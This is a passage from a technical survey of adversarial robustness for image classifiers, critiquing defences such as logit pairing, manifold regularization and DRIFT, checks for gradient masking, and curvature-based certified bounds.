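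As a longer-term remedy, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* proposes separate losses for the attacker and the defender. The attacker would optimize an objective tied to misclassification, and the defender would minimize a smooth loss on the examples the attacker produces. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, traces the problem to the usual zero-sum formulation of adversarial training, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. For evaluation, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one is already an objective tied to misclassification. Croce and Hein observe that the maximum of this difference is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. By contrast, no fixed cross-entropy value separates all correct answers from all wrong ones. A gradient search can still miss the maximum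 of the logit difference, as the one-input example shows, but a search that finds it can't end on a correctly classified image while an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the cube.

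## Logit pairing and manifold regularization under stronger attacks

Logit pairing and manifold regularization penalize differences between the network's outputs at two inputs, without using derivatives as SOAR does. The reported gains in robustness, measured with PGD, were unusually large for both defences, but stronger tests gave much less favourable results.

### Pairing an image with its adversarial version

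Kannan and colleagues started from multi-step adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. This teaches the network the correct label for both, but not that an adversarial image is a version of one particular clean image. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, adds that information by penalizing the distance between the two sets of logits:

J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

Here J is the adversarial training loss, f(x) is the vector of logits, x̃ is the adversarial version of x, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

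Kannan and colleagues also tried two cheaper methods that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes the size of the logits. Both worked best with random noise added to the training images. The table gives accuracy under white-box attacks:

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | ALP | Cheaper method |
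|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean pairing) |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% | – |

ALP gained about three points on the two small datasets and 24 points on ImageNet with an Inception v3. A ResNet-101 trained with ALP did slightly better, at 30.2%.

The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. Crossing the cube from one face to the opposite one takes 32/255. An attack that starts near the wrong face, or moves the wrong way at first, can therefore run out of steps before it recovers. On the two-pixel surface with κ = 2, an attack with steps of the same relative size needs all ten to get from the centre to the maximum.

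The attacks also targeted a single wrong class, either a random one or the one the network rated least likely. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by changing the prediction from one breed of dog to a similar one, which they did not consider meaningful. But a network that is hard to fool into predicting an unlikely class may still be easy to fool into predicting a likely one, so the 27.9% comes from a less demanding test than an untargeted attack. AutoAttack's targeted attacks instead try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

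### What remained of logit pairing

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) examined ALP in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made the loss surface harder for gradient attacks to search without making the network truly robust. ALP kept some robustness, presumably from the adversarial training it includes, but was not drastically better than adversarial training alone. If that holds on ImageNet too, most of the sevenfold gain there arose because the attack was weak.

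Croce and Hein later cited this work as evidence that PGD's success depends heavily on its step size. Auto-PGD's automatic step size was partly a response to that problem.

A network could satisfy the ALP penalty without being robust by weakening the training attack, as in single-step adversarial training. Suppose the two-pixel surface describes the gap between a wrong logit and the correct one, and training uses FGSM. The gap changes by 1.1 − κ at FGSM's corner. At κ = 1.1 the change is zero and the pairing is perfect, but the gap still rises by 2.0 at the corner (1, 1). The smallest achievable worst-case rise is 1.0, at κ = 0.1. Pairing removes the incentive to raise κ past 1.1, whereas adversarial training with FGSM keeps rewarding a larger κ. ALP uses a multi-step attack, which is harder to weaken in this way, but the penalty still depends on the adversarial examples that attack finds.

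The methods that take less compute constrain the model even less, because they penalize logits only on clean or noisy images. Halving every logit lowers both penalties without changing any prediction, so every adversarial example remains. The cross-entropy loss limits how far the logits can shrink, but neither penalty directly moves the decision boundary away from an image.

### Comparing opposite corners of the cube

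*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) proposed a defence that runs no attack during training. A classifier is stable at an image if it assigns the same class everywhere in the cube, and robust if that class is also correct. Stability doesn't depend on labels, so the defence encourages it by comparing outputs at random points.

The idea comes from manifold regularization, an older technique which assumes that realistic data lie near a surface of low dimension (a manifold) and favours functions that change slowly along it. For each training image, the revised version of the method draws a random corner of the cube, x + ρ, where every entry of ρ is ε or −ε. It also takes the opposite corner, x − ρ, and penalizes the difference between the outputs:

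‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖²

This needs only two extra evaluations of the network per image. Because the corners are opposite, the curvature term ½ρᵀHρ in a second-order Taylor expansion of one output is the same at both and cancels in the difference. That leaves 2ρᵀg, where g is the gradient of that output. Its square averages 4ε²‖g‖₂² over random corners, so the output penalty acts much like a penalty on the slope. On the two-pixel surface, the output penalty doesn't depend on κ.

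### Keeping the same ReLUs switched on

A separate term penalizes changes in the slope. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and off for that input, and inputs with the same pattern share one linear piece of the network. If every point in the cube has the same pattern, the logits are exactly linear there, and one FGSM step on the gap between two logits finds the gap's maximum within the cube.

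The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of ReLUs whose state differs. Training can't minimize this count directly, because it changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jin and Rinard instead compare the inputs to each ReLU, a at one corner and b at the other, using a smooth substitute:

|tanh(αa) − tanh(αb)|

With α = 8, as in their experiments, the penalty is below 0.001 for inputs of 0.5 and 1, which leave the ReLU on at both corners. It is almost 2 for inputs of −0.5 and 0.5, which switch the ReLU. Inputs of −0.01 and 0.01 also switch it, but the penalty is only 0.16. The smaller penalty makes sense because a ReLU that stays near zero has little effect on the output.

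The Hamming penalty targets the mechanism that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their one-layer network, where noise switched on many ReLUs and changed the gradient's direction. But the penalty counts all ReLUs equally, whatever their outgoing weights. If a few ReLUs with large outgoing weights switched while most stayed stable, the gradient might still change direction sharply.

### 70%, 40% and 1.35%

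Jin and Rinard's claims changed a great deal between versions of the paper. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Test | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, PreActResNet18 | PGD, 200 steps, 10 restarts | 90.91% | 70.08% |
| Released checkpoint of the first version | AutoAttack | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Revised version | PGD adapted to the defence | – | 40% |
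| Revised version, small convolutional network | Mathematical proof | – | 21% |

The AutoAttack result comes from the attack's code repository, not from the paper that introduced it. In the repository, *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein (2020) link the result to the first version of the defence's paper and to a specific file of trained weights. They list the defence's reported accuracy as 71.22%, whereas its paper gives 70.08%, and the clean accuracy also differs by 0.07 points. The file may therefore hold a different training run from the one in the paper, though this hardly matters next to a drop of almost 70 points. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public ranking of defences, gives the same clean and robust accuracies as the repository under the first version's title, *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*.

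Unlike the short ALP evaluation, the PGD test allowed up to 2,000 gradient steps per image, but, as with SOAR, computation alone did not expose the weakness. The repository lists only the combined AutoAttack score, so it is unclear which of the four attacks succeeded and whether the problem was the loss, the choice of target or the gradients themselves.

The 1.35% does not apply to the revised method. In the first version, only the Hamming penalty used opposite corners, and the output penalty compared different images in a batch. Nothing in that version directly limited the network's slope inside the cube, so even a network with a perfectly stable activation pattern could have been steep enough to fool. In the revised paper, Jin and Rinard calculate that, on CIFAR-10, comparing separate images gives almost no information, because the 50,000 training images are too few to cover even 16 dimensions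 and each image has 3,072.

The 40% figure is more believable and roughly level with the scores of the CURE networks, but it is still an upper bound from an attack. The 21% figure is a lower bound from an exact verification method, but it is for a much smaller network with two convolutional layers, so the two figures are not bounds on the same model's robustness.

### Why random corners reveal little about the worst one

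Jin and Rinard justify sampling corners by arguing that if a set of points shares an activation pattern, so does every point in their convex hull. The sampled corners would then only need to enclose the cube for the whole cube to share the pattern. The claim about convex hulls is correct when the patterns are identical. But two opposite corners enclose only the line segment between them, and enclosing the whole cube takes all 2³⁰⁷² corners.

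Random corners are also mild perturbations. Suppose an output is linear, all 3,072 entries of its gradient have the same size, and the worst corner changes the output by 5.5. A random corner typically changes it by about 0.1, because most of the pixel changes cancel. The chance that a random corner changes the output by even half the maximum is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

If the output is linear, penalizing changes at random corners can still limit the worst case, because the average change there determines the length of the gradient and a heavy enough penalty keeps it short. If the output isn't linear, a ReLU deep in the network may stay off at every corner sampled in training and switch on only when thousands of pixels move in a coordinated way, so neither penalty would measure its effect. An attacker who follows gradients looks for such coordinated changes. If the gradient at the image doesn't reveal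 them, a search that uses another loss or no gradients might.

ALP has the opposite limitation. Its training attack does look for coordinated changes, but the penalty covers only the ones that the attack finds.

### The two failures in proportion

Manifold regularization was an extreme case. Its drop of 69.87 points is larger than any in the AutoAttack paper, where the largest was 64.25 points, for an MNIST network. That paper tested neither the manifold-regularized network nor ALP. Of its 49 deterministic models, 13 lost more than ten points, 8 lost between five and ten, and 28 ended within five points of their published accuracy.

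Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defences, whose output can vary between runs on the same image. Averaging over the randomness, they found lower accuracy than published in all nine tests, and the gap was more than ten points in seven of them.

The four attacks varied in usefulness on the deterministic models. The table shows how often each attack alone beat the published evaluation, and the furthest it fell short of the best individual attack.

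| Attack | Lower than published, of 49 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, difference of logits ratio | 45 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

The 89-point shortfall came from a CIFAR-10 network trained with an alternative to the softmax cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted version.

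These differences changed the ranking of defences. Eight CIFAR-10 networks had a higher published accuracy than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues but a lower one under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences were variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

High clean accuracy was a warning sign in this group. Nine of the CIFAR-10 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations classified more than 89.9% of clean images correctly, and all nine lost at least 15 points under AutoAttack. The manifold regularization network, at 90.84%, fits this pattern. But high clean accuracy doesn't rule out robustness. Croce and Hein's repository lists a much larger network, trained with additional data, with 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack.

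## Tests for a misleading loss surface

Up to 2,000 PGD steps per image did not expose the weakness of the first manifold regularization network, so evaluators need other ways to check whether a gradient attack is working. Most of the standard checks date from 2018 and 2019. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues argued that a model can become resistant to the attack used to evaluate it without becoming robust. They used gradient-free attacks to cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues drew on this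 experience to advise evaluators in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

| Check | What it can detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | A search that stopped too early or in a poor local maximum | The search converges on the wrong objective, as on the SOAR network |
| A different attack loss | Saturated probabilities, or a loss that can peak at a correctly classified image | The new loss has weaknesses of its own |
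| A gradient-free attack | Gradients that hide adversarial examples, if this attack beats the gradient attack | It is usually the weaker search, so its defeat proves little |
| An unlimited perturbation | A broken attack, if any accuracy remains | The attack works far from the image but not close to it |
| Transferred examples | Weaknesses that the model's own gradients miss | The examples may not transfer |
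| Measuring γ or gradient alignment | A slope that changes within the cube | The search for γ can miss the maximum, and random points can miss a narrow bend |
| A plot of the loss surface | Visible roughness in two directions | Thousands of other directions remain unseen |

Measurements and plots are harder to interpret than attacks because they produce no adversarial examples. For instance, a large γ doesn't mean an evaluation is wrong, since ordinary networks have very curved loss surfaces and PGD still reduces their accuracy to zero.

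### An attack with no limit

At a radius of 255/255, every pixel can take any value, so the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. An attack that leaves accuracy above zero at this radius has failed.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked 1,000 images that each classifier had labelled correctly, half of them marked and half blank. On one ResNet-20, PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 16.6% at a radius of 4/255 and at every larger radius up to 255/255. Auto-PGD became less effective as the radius grew, leaving 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255. Every perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one, so a working attack could not get weaker as the radius grew. The classifiers included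 no defence, so ordinary training alone had masked the gradients.

The cause was a gradient of exactly zero. On a second ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images.

Mahmood and colleagues repaired the attack by changing its loss. The denominator of the difference of logits ratio includes the third-highest logit, which a two-class network doesn't have, so they kept only the numerator, the wrong logit minus the correct one. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two logits and contains no probabilities that could round to zero. Without the denominator, the loss depends on the scale of the logits again, but this rarely affects an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

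The table shows accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss.

| ResNet-20 trained on | Attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and borderline marks | Logit gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

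The repaired attack found no robustness in the first network. The second network still classified every image correctly at 4/255, so the broken and repaired attacks gave the same result on it. A failed check shows that the attack is unreliable, but the model may still be robust.

The check also doesn't measure the error at the radius of interest. On another classifier, a VGG-16, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy clearly failed at 255/255, leaving 45.3% accuracy. But from 4/255 to 64/255, its results were within 0.3 percentage points of the repaired attack's.

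### How rounding corrupts the gradient

For two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

p_w ∇z_w − (1 − p_y) ∇z_y

where y is the correct class and w the wrong one. The weights p_w and 1 − p_y are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds them separately. In the usual 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Once the correct logit leads by more than about 17, p_y rounds to 1 and the second term disappears. The attack then follows only the gradient of the wrong logit.

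The weight p_w stays nonzero for longer as the lead grows, because floating-point numbers can be very small. They keep full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a lead of about 87. Beyond that lead, p_w can also become zero, and then the attack has no direction to follow.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem of zero gradients by comparing two similar images of borderline marks. The logits for one were 18.5 and −18.1, a difference of 36.6, and the gradient was nonzero. The logits for the other were 49.2 and −48.6, a difference of 97.8, and the gradient was exactly zero. A random start does not reliably fix this because the gradient is often zero at later steps too. Graphics processors can make zero gradients more common by using a less precise number format for convolutions.

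Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extended the analysis to any number of classes. Let Δ be the lead of the highest logit, z₁, over the second-highest, z₂. Before computing the cross-entropy, they multiply every logit by c = t/Δ. While the image is still correctly classified, their bound on the relative error in the main term of the gradient is

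ε_max / ( c(1 − p₁) · |∇(z₂ − z₁)| )

Here ε_max is the precision of the number format and p₁ is the highest probability after rescaling. The best t makes c(1 − p₁) as large as possible. If t is too large, p₁ gets too close to 1, and if t is too small, the factor c shrinks the gradient. With two classes, c(1 − p₁) equals (t/Δ)/(1 + eᵗ). This peaks at t ≈ 1.28, where the wrong class has about 22% of the probability. The logits change as the attack proceeds, so Yu and colleagues recompute t at every step.

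Their bound treats the rounding error as a fixed amount. This is reasonable for 1 − p_y, but small floating-point numbers keep their relative precision until they get close to the bottom of the format's range. A tiny gradient can therefore still point in the right direction.

Yu and colleagues compared attack losses on published networks, running PGD for 100 steps with each loss. One was a CIFAR-10 network with saturated probabilities, apparently the one that Croce and Hein examined in 2020. Its accuracy under attack was 79.12% with the cross-entropy, 40.12% with the rescaled cross-entropy and 40.07% with the gap between logits. AutoAttack, which takes far more computation, reduced it to 39.77%. The difference of logits ratio was less effective than the plain gap, leaving accuracy at 45.10%, so an alternative loss can also miss adversarial examples.

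On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rounding error may not explain all of this drop, because rescaling also changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class. On one of these networks, accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack, so reducing numerical error isn't always enough to make an attack reliable.

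### Replacing the gradient with noise

A quick way to test whether a gradient contains any useful information is to replace it with a random vector. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) applied this test to a purification defence, which compresses and reconstructs each image before passing it to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The compression models in the study included Hyperprior, which aims to reproduce the original pixels, and CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism. At high realism, CRDR fills in plausible detail that compression had removed, such as the texture of leaves.

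Hyperprior's own gradients were almost useless to the attacker. At 4/255, 400 steps of PGD with these gradients left accuracy at 78.92%, compared with 79.20% with no attack and 79.22% with a random vector in place of the gradient through Hyperprior.

Räber and colleagues then tried attacks that use other sources of gradients. Two of these attacks use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence to compute its output, but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The table shows accuracy at 4/255 after ten steps.

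| Source of the gradient | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| The whole defended model | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| The classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| BPDA, treating the defence as if it changed nothing | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, using a network trained to imitate the defence | 0.98% | 47.62% |
| CRDR at another realism setting | – | 34.50% |

Hyperprior's true gradient was the worst choice for the attack, and the imitation network showed that the defence has almost no robustness. The true gradient worked much better on CRDR, but gradients from another realism setting worked slightly better still, which suggests mild masking.

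CRDR's result also depended heavily on the number of attack steps. At high realism, accuracy fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400. The paper's main comparison uses ten steps, so it overstates CRDR's robustness by about 15 points. High realism still helped under the longest attack, where the low-realism version's accuracy was only 7.68%.

Räber and colleagues also argue that the radius doesn't affect gradient masking, and conclude that a model's accuracy at a small radius is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at a large one. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gradient can be misleading close to the image and useful farther away, as in the adversarially trained Inception v3. A larger cube also contains more adversarial examples, so even a poor search is more likely to find one.

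### Smooth substitutes for a discrete defence

Some defences include a discrete operation that has no useful gradient. The defence in Wang (2026), *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a final stage to adversarially trained networks. A standard classifier first assigns every image in a batch to a class. The defence averages the internal features of the images in each class and mixes this average with a stored one. For each image, it then predicts the class whose mixed average is closest to that image's features.

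The assignment uses argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. Most small changes to the image don't change which class is picked, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. When another class's score becomes the highest, the assignment switches abruptly and the class averages move, so a gradient computed just before the switch may point the wrong way just after it.

BPDA can supply a gradient by using the smooth softmax in place of argmax when computing derivatives. But the real output still jumps from one attack step to the next. Wang therefore builds adversarial examples on two smooth surrogate models and tests them on the real defence:

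- The standard classifier alone. Changing its answer also changes the class averages that the defence relies on.
- A copy of the defence that uses softmax throughout, which gives the attack a continuous surface to search.

Wang also runs the gradient-free Square Attack on the real defence and reports the lowest accuracy from any of the attacks.

The surrogates had already proved useful during development. An early version that relied only on the batch averages appeared robust, but attacks crafted on the standard classifier defeated it.

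For the final version, Wang reports gains in robust accuracy of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. Most of these gains are small enough that they could come from weaker attacks on the defended networks. An attacker can use the exact gradients of an original network, but attacks on the defence have to transfer from its surrogates. Square Attack should expose severe masking, but it is usually too weak to settle a difference of two points. Taking the lowest accuracy under any single attack is also more lenient than AutoAttack's method, which counts an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.

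### What a plot of the loss can show

An evaluator plots a loss surface by picking two directions in the input space and computing the loss on a grid of points around an image. Räber and colleagues did this after successful 100-step attacks and reported the standard deviation of the loss over each plot. It was 0.0544 for the classifier alone, 0.3343 with CRDR at low realism and 0.3156 with CRDR at high realism. They conclude that greater realism does not increase gradient masking, because the surface gets no rougher.

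The numbers are consistent with this, but both defended surfaces varied about six times as much as the undefended one. The standard deviation also doesn't separate slope from curvature. A steep surface has a high standard deviation even if it is perfectly linear, and a badly misleading surface has a low one if the loss is small everywhere.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) rely more directly on a plot, presenting a smooth, nearly planar loss surface as evidence that their ImageNet defence doesn't depend on gradient obfuscation. The defence passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through an unmodified classifier. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, and an attacker who averages over the filters gets conflicting signals. GradAlign, by contrast, aligns gradients at different points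 of the cube.

The loss in their plot varies by only about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A saturated loss would also look flat and smooth, so the plot can't rule out masking caused by saturation.

The plot also covers a tiny region. Its directions have a Euclidean length of 1, so its range of 3/255 in each direction limits the length of the whole perturbation, whereas the attack can change every pixel by 4/255. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the attack's perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 6.1. The corners of the plot are 0.017 from the image, about 0.3% of that distance, and a typical pixel there changes by about a hundredth of one brightness level. The effect of curvature shrinks with the square of the distance, so curvature that changed the loss by 1 at the edge of the attack's range would change it by less than 10⁻⁵ in the plot.

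Saturation probably doesn't explain the small variation, because Guesmi and Shafique report a median gradient length of 1.67 for one defended model, a ViT-B/16. A random direction in a space of about 150,000 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so with a gradient of that length we would expect the loss to vary by roughly 10⁻⁴ over such a short distance. Almost any smooth network would therefore produce a similar plot, whether or not its gradients mislead an attack.

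Guesmi and Shafique also compared the computed slope with the actual change in the loss along random directions. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the step size. They consider this small, but it is at least as large as the slope being checked, because a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of about 0.004 in a random direction.

### DRIFT under stronger attacks

The attack results are more informative than the plot. Square Attack left the defended ViT-B/16 with 77.30% accuracy at 4/255. The attacker didn't know about the defence, so the result doesn't show whether a gradient-free search of the defended model would beat a gradient attack.

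An attacker who knows about the filters can average gradients over several random choices, a method called expectation over transformation. Accuracy under PGD then depended on the number of samples per step:

| Radius | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

Guesmi and Shafique use five samples for their main results. These results therefore overestimate robustness by at least 19 points at 4/255, and accuracy was still falling at 20 samples. The reported attacks draw random samples, but if the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, an attacker could compute the gradient for each of the four filters and average them exactly, which would take less computation than five random samples.

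The paper also emphasizes results from a weaker attack, which used BPDA and treated the filters as if they changed nothing. The ViT-B/16 kept 64.17% accuracy under this attack. The filters are differentiable, so this approximation is unnecessary. With the true gradients and the same number of samples, accuracy was 56.74%.

Without the two training terms that separate the filters' gradients, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 8.47%. Almost all the measured robustness therefore depends on making the gradients differ, and it shrinks as the attacker averages those gradients better. DRIFT seems to rely at least partly on gradient masking, although these results don't show how much of the remaining 38.57% accuracy would hold under a stronger attack.

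### Checking the attack itself

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic indicators of problems in an attack's run and suggests a fix for each kind of failure. One indicator flags missing or zero gradients, which would have caught the problem in the ballot classifiers. Another flags an attack that stops while its loss is still improving. A third detects an attack that passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly. An attack with usable gradients that converges on the wrong objective is harder to catch this way, because its run can look normal.

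Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a test of the attack itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replace the defended network's final layer with a two-class layer, trained so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the allowed distance of the image. They then run the attack used in the defence's original evaluation. If the attack doesn't find an adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

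Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, since the planted examples may be easier to find than those of the original model. The new final layer also produces its own logits, so the test could miss a fault in the original layer, such as the extreme logits that erased the ballot classifiers' gradients.

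## What a proven bound on curvature guarantees

A bound on curvature can show that an image has no adversarial example nearby, provided that the bound holds at every point the attacker might reach and not just at the image. The tests in the previous section can't show this, though they can show that an attack is too weak.

### From one point to a whole region

Take the correct class and one wrong class, and call the difference between their logits the margin. The classifier prefers the correct class as long as the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is m at the image, its gradient there has length G, and no eigenvalue of its Hessian exceeds K in absolute value anywhere in the surrounding region. By Taylor's theorem, a perturbation of Euclidean length r lowers the margin by at most

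Gr + ½Kr²

The decision between the two classes can't change until this drop reaches m, which gives a safe distance of

r = (√(G² + 2Km) − G) / K

If the margin m and its gradient norm G are both 1 and the curvature bound K is 4, a perturbation of length r can reduce the margin by at most r + 2r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.5. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 can therefore change the decision, whatever loss or search the attacker uses.

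The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives the same 0.5 from the curvature at the image alone, but only by assuming that the surface is exactly quadratic. Without that assumption, curvature measured at one point guarantees nothing. For example, suppose the margin falls along one direction as

1 − r − 2r² − 1000 · max(0, r − 0.1)³

The slope and curvature at the image are still 1 and 4, so the formula again gives 0.5. But the last term takes effect at a distance of 0.1, and the margin turns negative at about 0.19. Within a distance of 0.2, the curvature reaches 604. Setting K = 604 gives a safe distance of 0.056, which is correct but cautious.

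### Finding the closest adversarial example

The formula uses three numbers and assumes the worst about everything else. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, obtained larger safe distances, or certificates, by also using the network's actual outputs. They look for the point closest to the image x at which the margin f is zero. Searching for it directly is hard because f can curve up and down, so they choose a number η and minimize

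½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′)

This minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the decision boundary, so any η gives a valid certificate, and maximizing over η gives the largest one. The first term adds a curvature of 1 in every direction, while the second can subtract at most |η|K. If |η| is at most 1/K, the sum is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

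For the one-dimensional margin 1 − r − 2r², the best η is 1/6 and the minimum lies at r = 0.5, which matches the formula. No other margin with m = G = 1 and K = 4 gives a smaller certificate. If the minimum lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example for that pair of classes.

The same reasoning applies to attacks, so if the curvature is low enough, an attack that follows gradients provably finds the worst perturbation. Singla and Feizi searched for the lowest margin in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 and used a condition that, when met, proves the result is the lowest. On a four-layer MNIST network trained with a penalty on the curvature bound K, the condition held for every test image, compared with none when the network was trained without the penalty.

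### Bounding curvature layer by layer

Nobody can measure the Hessian at every point, so Singla and Feizi derive K from the weights. In a two-layer network, the Hessian of the margin is

W₁ᵀ D W₁

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights and D is a diagonal matrix with one entry per hidden unit. Each entry multiplies the unit's effect on the margin by the second derivative of its activation function. Only that second derivative depends on the image. If it always stays between two known limits, substituting the limits gives a bound that holds for all images at once.

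In deeper networks, each hidden layer i contributes a term of the same kind:

K = h · (a₁²s₁ + a₂²s₂ + …)

Here h is the largest second derivative of the activation function, a_i is an upper bound on how fast the inputs to layer i can change with the pixels, and s_i is an upper bound on how strongly any unit in that layer can affect the margin. Each a_i is the previous one times the activation function's steepest slope times the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector. If every layer can double a vector's length, a_i² is 4, 16 and 64 in the first three layers.

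This is why the method needs smooth activation functions such as softplus, the sigmoid or tanh. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite h exists. (For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead found a quadratic function that always lies below the margin.)

Training adds the curvature bound K, multiplied by a weight γ, to the loss. K covers the whole input space, whereas CURE and LLR measure curvature or non-linearity only at sampled points, so the surface could in principle still be highly curved elsewhere. The full method, curvature-based robust training (CRT), also trains on adversarial examples from the convex search.

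### Certified accuracy on small networks

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate exceeds a given radius. Singla and Feizi compared CRT with COAP and CROWN-IBP, two certified training methods of the time. The table shows their results for fully connected networks on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The CRT networks use softplus and the others use ReLU.

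| Layers | CRT, clean | CRT, certified | COAP, certified | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 44.29% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 44.21% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 44.66% | 43.83% |

CRT also had higher clean accuracy than the other networks, which classified 84% to 90% of clean images correctly. Its lead in certified accuracy was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the four-layer networks reached 49.6% with CRT and 48.08% with CROWN-IBP.

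These certificates cover only the wrong class with the highest logit. A full guarantee needs a certificate for every wrong class, which could lower CRT's figures. The comparison favours CRT if the other two methods' figures had to account for every wrong class.

The radius is also small compared with the changes allowed in ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, which are often up to 0.3 per pixel. A Euclidean ball of radius 1.58 contains every combination of pixel changes only if each change is limited to about 0.056.

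### How depth loosens the bound

The product of the layers' stretching factors is usually far larger than the stretch any real image undergoes, and the gap grows with each layer. To measure this gap, Singla and Feizi compared K with the largest eigenvalues they found at test images, averaging both over pairs of classes. All the networks below use sigmoid activations and CRT, with or without the penalty on K. The last two columns are for a radius of 0.5.

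| Layers | Penalty γ | Largest eigenvalue found | Proven K | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 96.17% | 95.04% |
| 3 | 0 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 90.26% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 83.04% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 96.28% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.70% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 94.65% | 93.41% |

Without the penalty, the curvature bound for the four-layer network is almost 4,000 times the largest curvature found. At m = G = 1, a K of 343,582 gives a safe distance of 0.0024. The penalty reduces the ratio to about 6. The network's robust accuracy, at least against the leading wrong class, must then lie between 93.41% and 94.65%.

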